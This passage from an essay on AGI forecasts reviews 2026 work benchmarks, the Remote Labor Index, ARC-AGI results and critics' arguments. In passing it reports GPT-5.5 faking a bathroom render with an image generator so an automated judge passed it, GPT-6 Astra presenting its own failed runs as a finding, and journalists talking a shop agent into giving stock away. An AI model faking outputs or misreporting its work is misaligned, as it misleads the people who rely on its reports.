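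Besiroglu won his bet about mathematics against Litt, a leading expert, yet he has expected AGI later than most forecasters who publish their dates. A forecaster can expect AI to write excellent proofs and still think it will take much longer to do most jobs.

AGI also requires the abilities that AI acquires last, and mathematics was among the first. If a single occupation is holding up LEAP's test, further progress in mathematics won't bring the date forward. The record in mathematics is a much stronger reason to doubt late dates for an automated coder, because software engineers, like mathematicians, can often test a result by running it, and forecasters have already underestimated the pace of progress in programming. The record justifies a smaller shift toward earlier dates for other office work, because nobody yet knows how well models learn tasks whose results only people can judge.

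## How AI does at work outside mathematics

Computers can check proofs, but they can't reliably judge much of the other mental work people are paid to do, such as logos, floor plans and research proposals. A system that proved every open conjecture but drew poor floor plans would still fail LEAP's test for AGI.

AI's strength in mathematics doesn't fully carry over even to programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the Epoch Capabilities Index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. There are far fewer measurements of design, management and research planning, because skilled people have to examine every result.

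### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do his own job. His approach, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, was to pick tasks that people do regularly, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. The AI agents failed every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

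Epoch AI has since extended the test to five categories of its work, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes. A model gets a task, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and has to gather the background and use the tools that an employee would. People grade the result against a *rubric*, a list of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the share of requirements met, and at 100% Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to the model.

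In Epoch AI's October round of tests, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models for another round, published on 17 November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect of a contractor. The two leaders are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an index built from benchmarks did not reflect a large difference in how well they do this work.

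The finding that no model passed any task partly reflects how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It had already removed one, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always make AI look short of the standard.

The errors were mostly failures of judgement. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but its chart was too crowded to read easily, while a human designer's was simple. In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts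 and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness in an agent that is supposed to check itself.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, since models may be meeting the easier requirements first. Simple arithmetic gives another reason. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model meets each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all ten is p¹⁰:

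- at p = 65%, about 1%
- at p = 82%, about 14%
- at p = 95%, about 60%
- at p = 99%, about 90%

These figures are only illustrative, because real failures tend to cluster. But they show how scores could climb for years while hardly any results are usable as they stand, and then a few more points could make most of them usable. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 long professional tasks with checkable outcomes, the leading model scores an average of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

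The tasks come from one small research organisation, Epoch AI, which also wrote the standard and did the grading. They may be unusually hard for AI because much of the work is deciding what is interesting, or unusually easy because nearly all of it happens on a computer and the staff know how to write instructions for a model.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from work that freelancers had done for pay. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains how they put it together:

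1. They gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. The work includes architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis.
2. Each project has the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and a record of its cost and how long it took. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633.
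3. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version.
4. Trained reviewers compare the two and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The share that pass is the *automation rate*.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the 240 projects, or 6. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives scores from a July 2026 update of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's score as 16.1% at the time.) Fable 5 still leads the leaderboard, but Anthropic has since released two newer versions, so the best available model would probably score higher.

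At this speed, the automation rate doubles about every three and a half months. As with FrontierMath, the forecast depends heavily on the type of line used. A straight line through the two scores reaches 50% in mid-2028, while a log-odds line reaches it in early 2027. Two scores are a weak basis for a forecast, and some of the rise came from a better test set-up. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. In July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more, and each project could run for up to 24 hours. The testers also added a second agent, which criticised the first agent's work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of set-up, so better models probably account for much of the gain.

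Cost is also an obstacle, at least for now. If every project used Fable 5's full $150 budget and clients accepted 15.8% of the results, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the freelancers' average of $633. Most projects cost less than the limit, so the true figure is lower, but someone also has to check all the results to find the good ones.

The first agents often failed in basic ways, and some projects failed in more than one. Reviewers judged 45.6% of the failed projects to be of poor quality, with some drawings and models that looked like a child's. In 35.7%, something was missing, such as the end of a video. Files were unusable in 17.6%, and 14.8% were inconsistent, as when a house changed shape between two views. The newer models' faults are subtler. Fable 5's version of an engagement ring looks good at first, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude.

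### Who checks the work?

In the same update, the Center for AI Safety tested whether AI could do the reviewing by building an automated judge that opens both versions in the proper software and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The testers tuned the judge on earlier models until its overall pass rate matched the human reviewers', but it passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

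A floor plan project shows how such errors can arise. GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. It made a crude model, then used an image generator to fake the picture. A reviewer who opens the 3D model can see this at once, but a judge that operates the software badly may look only at the picture. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

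Such a judge is no substitute for Lean in training, because a model trained to please it might only get better at faking pictures. (Human reviewers make mistakes too. Scale Labs reports that they agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but when almost every project fails, this is a low bar. Two reviewers who each passed a random 3% would agree 94% of the time.)

The freelance results also conflict with an assumption behind time horizons, that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate doesn't fall as tasks take people longer, and if anything it increases slightly. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A forecaster therefore can't predict when AI will do the rest of office work by adding a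 fixed delay to METR's trend for software.

Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in software usability, has a different rule for predicting which tasks AI will master first. In *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?* (2026), he argues that AI masters design tasks in order of how easily people can check the results, and that it improves just as fast at hard-to-check tasks but starts later. He expects AI to beat people at every checkable task in his field by 2030, leaving people to decide what is worth doing and to get colleagues to agree. Results on the Remote Labor Index fit this pattern of a late start and fast growth, but whether the growth will last until AI reaches professional quality is still unknown.

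### Work with no fixed brief

Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests, GDPval and APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI systems that score higher to be more useful, but point out that the tests' tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. In most jobs, someone first has to find out what the client wants, and the client may then change their mind.

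Results on open-ended research are weaker. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as useful as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. The comparison used a single technique, so an easier one could have given a very different figure.

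Scores vary widely with the choice of tasks. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the most capable AI to earn the most money, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12%.

| Test | Kind of work | Best result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | One research organisation's own tasks | 82% | Requirements met; no task passed |
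| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks with checkable outcomes | 45.9% | Tasks passed |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Freelance projects | 15.8% | Projects a client would accept |
| Owen and Bye, October 2026 | Inventing a machine-learning technique | 15% | Share of the human technique's gain |
| GDPx, November 2026 | High-value professional tasks | 12% | Benchmark score |

Running even a small shop requires dealing with customers for weeks, which none of these tests involves. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers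 talk it into discounts.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly made a profit. But that same month, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar agent in their newsroom to give its stock away, and it lost hundreds of dollars. Much of the difficulty was in resisting people who wanted something from the agent, which a test with a fixed task can't measure. Both experiments are a year old and used much weaker models than today's, so they are better evidence of what makes such work hard than of how well AI would do it now.

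### Use, profits and jobs

If AI were already doing much of the world's office work, business statistics should show it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Many people use it only occasionally. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they use it every day.

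In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The survey counts a company the same way whether AI raised its profit by a tenth of a percent or by half, so the total effect could have grown a good deal even though the share didn't change.

AI companies' sales have grown much faster, but the $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had passed by July 2026 is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Revenue understates the value of the work, since customers pay less than the product is worth to them and competition may keep prices low. Even so, AI companies' sales are tiny next to the trillions of dollars a year that employers spend on office salaries.

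Studies of young workers disagree about whether AI is already reducing their employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The French central bank's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring by much, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

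As the Canadian result suggests, the main difficulty with all such studies is separating AI's effect from other causes. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so young programmers would have had a harder time even if ChatGPT had not existed. Still, the American gap is consistent with an effect of AI, because junior staff get many of the clearly defined tasks, the kind on which models did best in Epoch AI's test.

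### Missing abilities or slow adoption?

Hong and colleagues attribute the small effects to the quality of the AI's work. An employee who receives a report that meets 82% of the requirements still has to find the 18% it misses, and checking can take much of the time the AI saved. Epoch AI changed its own way of working soon after a model became good enough at basic charts. On this view, use of AI should jump each time it becomes good enough at another task.

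Organisations can also be slow to adopt a tool that works. American factories were slow to adopt electricity because they had to rearrange their buildings around it. A company adopting AI has to decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes, give it access to private files and persuade staff to work differently. If these changes are the main obstacle, companies should be slow to use AI even for tasks it already does well, and a better model should make little difference in its first year.

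Existing figures don't cleanly separate the two explanations, missing abilities and slow adoption. The share of companies reporting an effect on profit stayed flat while models improved greatly, which suggests slow adoption. But even in July 2026 the best agent failed 84% of freelance projects, so many companies may have had little to adopt. High use among computing firms fits missing abilities, because AI is strongest at programming, but these firms also adopt new software quickly. The speed of revenue growth favours missing abilities, since customers evidently can spend heavily within months on a product they find useful.

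The two explanations also become harder to distinguish as AI improves. Today's models need people to divide up a job and check the pieces, which means reorganising the work. A system that met LEAP's definition could take on the whole job, much as an outside contractor does, so employers would have less to reorganise. The small effects on employment are therefore fairly strong evidence that no such system is on sale now. They are much weaker evidence about whether one will be on sale by 2028 or 2030, because AI that falls just short of the definition in most tasks could have almost the same small effects as AI that falls far short.

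### Physical work

Driverless cars do well on ordinary trips but still mishandle rare situations that most people would understand, and regulators can then restrict them, however good their average record is. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, whose cars now give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On 11 November 2026, however, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic.

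Whether this should delay a forecast of AGI depends on the definition. HLMI, full automation of labour and Metaculus's conditions include physical work, while LEAP's test and the automated coder leave it out. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) uses a still narrower definition, that AI should be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition, but acknowledges that it excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

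## Arguments about whether current methods can reach AGI

Fable 5.2 and its rivals still can't do most jobs. Some researchers think that more of the training that produced the models' current abilities will also produce the missing ones. Others, including 76% of respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey, doubt that it will be enough. Forecasts that extrapolate from past progress depend on the answer, because that progress will lead to AGI only if the methods behind it can supply everything AGI needs.

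### The case for more of the same

The argument in favour of current methods runs as follows:

1. AI models have become more capable as developers gave them more computing power, more data and, since 2024, much more practice on tasks that a computer can check.
2. Critics have repeatedly named abilities that this would never produce, and models have then acquired them.
3. Developers can keep increasing all three inputs for several more years.
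4. Current methods will therefore probably produce the remaining abilities too.

The first premise has mathematics behind it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the errors that language models make when predicting the next word:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of internal values that training adjusts, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. If a developer divides a growing computing budget well between N and D, the removable error shrinks roughly in proportion to computing raised to the power −0.15, so halving it takes about 90 times as much computing. This progress is dependable but expensive, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which level of error.

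Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, defends the second premise in the Understanding AI article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He recalls people saying that AI could talk but would never do mathematics, then that it could win contests but would never do research. Many mathematicians now say it will never build new theories. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI is more cautious. He thinks AI may prove unable to produce new ideas or may learn to with further training, and that the evidence so far fits either outcome.

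Burnham's caution seems right, because the barriers models have overcome are not a fair sample of all barriers. Critics can be proved wrong only about abilities that somebody knows how to test, and developers can usually train a model on anything they can test easily. The results of 2026 greatly strengthened the case for this second claim in mathematics and programming, but did much less to support it for abilities such as choosing a research question, for which good tests barely exist.

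### Chollet on learning new skills

François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, has the most developed argument on the other side. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his distinction between skill and intelligence: skill is like driving on existing roads, and intelligence is like building roads to new places. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he made this mathematical. Much simplified, his measure is

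intelligence ≈ (skill reached × unfamiliarity of the task) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience used)

averaged over many tasks. A program that has played a million games of chess may be very good at chess, but the huge amount of experience below the line means that it scores poorly for intelligence.

Chollet argues that more data alone won't produce AGI. He holds that AGI must be able to learn any skill a person can, about as efficiently, and that training on more data adds skills by adding experience without making a system a more efficient learner. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) also claimed that large-scale pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of data) had in practice stopped improving true generalisation.

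Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third uses small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) called the first version "the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world".

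| Test | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 33% before the 2024 competition | 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 0% for GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 | 91.25% in the 2026 competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in May | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's settings |

The early ARC-AGI-3 scores come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and the latest results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The first version of ARC-AGI lasted five years, the second less than two, and the third about six months.

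The way people beat the tests partly supports Chollet, because pretraining alone did stall on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entries in 2025 used a *refinement loop*, in which a system writes a candidate solution for one puzzle, checks it against the examples and revises it. Reasoning models do something similar in words. Chollet was right if "current methods" means only pretraining, but the tests have not revealed a limit if the term includes reasoning and refinement, which every leading company now uses.

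Chollet thinks the field needs a better method but will probably find one soon. He expects AGI by 2030, according to Summify's summary of one of his talks. He attributes the success of coding agents to checkable rewards rather than greater intelligence. His own laboratory is working on *program synthesis*, in which a computer searches for short programs that explain the data.

### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

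GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because of what the model could remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the problem, which the company found while testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part.

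OpenAI's settings keep the reasoning and replace a long history with a summary. On the public games, this raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. (The score depends on how few moves a player needs, which is why people who finish the games don't all get 100%.) The effect on Astra was larger, as these results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show:

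| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. Astra did better under OpenAI's settings with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard setup at maximum effort. The best run with OpenAI's settings also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model didn't keep repeating work. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar effect for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which rose from 30.16% to 99.95% when the Strands Agents developers ran it with their own agent software.

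The standard setup treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. The higher score is more informative about whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game at all, because the standard setup wipes a model's memory of its plans after each move, and nobody would test a person that way. The lower score does show a weakness in writing notes for oneself, which matters in jobs too long for any model's memory. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the standard setup.

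Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in moves even after AI could finish the games, so a prediction based on Chollet's view failed. The result doesn't refute his definition, though, because the comparison counts only experience within each game. Astra's training gave it vastly more prior experience than any person has, possibly including many similar puzzles, and Chollet's formula divides by all of that experience. The games are also small, with fixed rules and a definite end.

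### LeCun on the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops an alternative to language models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) gives his argument as of April. He argues that to act sensibly, a system has to predict what each possible action would lead to. This requires a *world model*, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. LeCun says language models learn to predict text and have no such model, so they cannot plan reliably and are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

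He supports this with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out. A large model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, receiving about two megabytes a second through the eyes:

- text: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes
- vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

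A small child has taken in as much raw data through sight alone as a model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet.

The figures are plausible, but the amount of raw data is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from it. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, whereas people write text to condense what they know. Children born blind miss nearly all of those 115 terabytes and still develop ordinary human intelligence. Leading models also train on images, so the calculation applies less and less to the systems companies are building.

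Evidence from 2026 went against the claim about planning. When ARC Prize's testers let Astra run its own code during the games, it wrote a small simulator for each one. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. This simulator is a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a simple world, and it was built by a system that he thought could not have one.

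LeCun's argument is stronger for physical work. In July he called language models "completely useless" with real signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), and cited the absence of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Even if he is right, this is mainly evidence that current methods can't reach AGI under definitions that include physical work. In April, LeCun said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path.

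### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus objects that language models make unpredictable errors that no competent person would make. He argues that the models generate plausible text without a dependable way of checking whether it is true. Most professional work needs such a check, because an employer can't hand over a task if someone must still check every line of the result. In his view, more training makes the errors rarer but doesn't remove their cause, so AGI will need other components, such as explicit rules and logic.

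METR's formula from the section on trend models can be used to estimate how much a model's time horizon shrinks when a higher success rate is required. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, so it completes a week's work half the time, and the curve has a slope of 1. Its horizon at a success rate p is then 40 × (1 − p)/p hours, so it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

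The same formula also suggests an answer to Marcus. If the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon and stays 6.6 doublings behind it. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a delay of about two years, so unreliability would postpone AGI but not prevent it. The calculation is uncertain because METR has little data on such high success rates, and a few persistent kinds of error could flatten the curve near the top.

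The mathematical results of 2026 can support either side. Error-prone models produced correct proofs, which suggests that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. But the models used Lean, which checks proofs against explicit logical rules and is the kind of component Marcus has long recommended. His argument still applies where no such checker exists.

Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a legal brief without inventing cases, mastering a new video game within hours, converting ordinary proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. According to the AGI Society, Marcus referred to these criteria again in September 2026 in response to Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. AI has since come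 very close to completing the proof task, and may already have done so. The video game task also looks close to completion, since OpenAI cites a run in which Sol won a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after Sol's training data ended. Writing a prize-worthy book is still a long way off.

### Karpathy and Sutton on learning from experience

A language model's internal numbers stop changing when training ends, so whatever it works out during one task is gone by the next unless some software saves it. A new employee, by contrast, usually learns from a mistake made in the first week and avoids it in the second. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed the inability to keep learning among the main defects of AI agents in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and guessed that fixing them all would take about a decade. If most jobs require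 this kind of learning, present models can't do most jobs.

Karpathy also criticised reinforcement learning because, when a model's final answer is right, training makes every step before it more likely in future, including mistakes that happened not to matter. People, by contrast, review their work and decide which steps helped.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, went further in an interview with Patel the month before. In his view, intelligence consists of having goals, acting, and learning from what happens. He argued that a language model learns what people say about the world but does not learn from what happens to it afterwards. Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using ever more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks language models go against that lesson because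 they depend on human writing.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly answers this objection, since the model acts, sees the outcome and changes. It also worked far better in mathematics than one would expect from Karpathy's criticism. Random mistakes don't consistently lead to success, so their effects tend to cancel out over many attempts. This training is wasteful, but companies could afford it.

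Getting models to learn after release is harder, and the best substitute so far is to let agents keep written records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a model that had not been trained on the test games. It used an openly available model and ran for nine hours on a single graphics card.

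The result shows that a model with fixed internal numbers can learn a new game from experience. Notes may not be enough for a job, though, because a game's rules fit on a page, while much of what experienced employees know is hard to put into words, such as what a particular client will dislike. A good test would be to give an agent the same job for six months and measure whether it makes fewer mistakes at the end than at the start.

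### A proof that learning human-like thought is intractable

The objections so far all depend on evidence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a mathematical proof instead. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method she likes and has perfect samples of how people behave in different situations. Her task is to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, and she needs to beat random guessing by only a small margin. The proof then goes like this:

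1. Consider an artificial problem. Someone supplies random samples of data and guarantees that either a short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara had proved that this problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.
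3. If the engineer had a fast method that always worked, she could use it to solve the artificial problem. She would run it on the samples and see whether the program it found beat chance.
4. So, unless nearly all computer scientists are wrong about such problems, she has no fast method. The time needed grows so quickly with the complexity of the situations that no realistic computer could keep up.

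The third step is the weak one because it holds only if the engineer's method must succeed on *every* possible set of data, including data constructed to hide its pattern, as a cipher does. Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Human behaviour is one highly regular source of data, and the proof doesn't show that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to establish that it is hard to learn, and would also have to account for how real learning systems favour some patterns over others.

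The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues uses nothing specific to human thought, so the same reasoning would show that no method can learn to tell cats from dogs. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is also NP-hard, but AI agents found proofs of several famous statements in 2026 without a method that works on every statement. The theorem rules out a universal learner, but building AGI doesn't require one.

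### Does mathematical ability carry over?

Proving theorems would be good evidence of general ability if training models to do it also made them better at other things. Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, expected the benefit to other tasks to be limited. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after the 2025 Olympiad results, he argues that for several years AI may be vastly better than people at mathematics but worse at most office jobs.

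Hilton uses "vastly better" to mean that AI can settle, within a few hours, any question that a human mathematician could have settled in ten years. He expected this to be possible within four to eight years because a computer can check the results. Developers would also need an automatic supply of suitably graded problems and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language, both of which looked achievable.

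He gave three reasons to expect broad automation later. First, progress had been slower where results were hard to check. Second, some jobs may require expensive training data that takes months to collect, such as records of how a business decision turned out, and he thought this could add two to five years or more. Third, AI companies' revenue was about 0.01% of world output. If it grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for itself, and tenfold again in the next four, it would still be about 1% of world output in 2033.

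The first reason has held up well, but the third has not, because OpenAI and Anthropic together were close to 0.1% of world output by July 2026, about three years ahead of that schedule. Hilton also set aside the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. One reader replied that the argument depended heavily on this assumption, since AI that is superhuman at everything easy to check would be very useful to AI companies. METR's findings at Anthropic make that reply stronger now than it was in 2025.

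AI hasn't fully met Hilton's mathematical standard either. It needed months of work with an expert to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and some Millennium problems remain open. But late 2026 looks much like the beginning of the period he described, with AI solving famous problems while clients reject most of its freelance work.

GPT-5.6 Sol gives a more direct test of whether mathematical ability carries over to other tasks. According to OpenAI, Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks, yet it scored 7.8% on puzzle games that ordinary people enjoy. Better memory raised its score, but it still did worse than the average person on the public games, so its mathematical ability evidently did not carry over to them. Within a few months, Astra was much better at both, perhaps because a shared skill had improved or because OpenAI had trained for both. ARC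 Prize's organisers favour the first explanation. Faisal reports that they think the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs drew on the same planning, memory and exploration as their games. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train a model on mathematics alone and measure what else improved.

If checking is what matters, the crucial question is whether AI can learn to check work that Lean cannot. A judge that could do this without being fooled would do more for general ability than a proof of another famous theorem. Another reader of Hilton's essay suspected that the 2025 Olympiad models had learned to judge ordinary written proofs, and argued that the same approach might extend to other fields. The judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance work accepted faked pictures, which suggests that extending the approach is difficult.

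### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, although solving them is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want.

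Tao had explained the reasoning in a lecture that summer, according to Understanding AI. He said mathematicians have several goals, including solving problems, understanding the world and building a community. These used to go together, because anyone who solved a hard problem had to understand it first and could then teach others. AI can advance one goal at the expense of the rest. Tao warned that people were very close to having a major result that nobody could understand or explain. The first version of the Riemann proof arrived less than four months later.

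People can cause the same damage. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, recalled in a 1994 essay that he had quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He didn't explain his ideas as well as he proved his results, and other mathematicians abandoned the subject.

The declaration is about what is good for mathematics, but it also bears on AGI. If a model can prove a theorem but can't explain it or say why it matters, the proof is evidence of a narrower ability than the same proof by a person. Litt similarly said that models do only a small part of what mathematicians do. But definitions such as LEAP's depend on whether AI can do the work, and an employer may not care whether it understands the work as a person would. The explanations are also improving. For example, the much shorter version of the Riemann proof appeared within days.

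### When is it fair to change the test?

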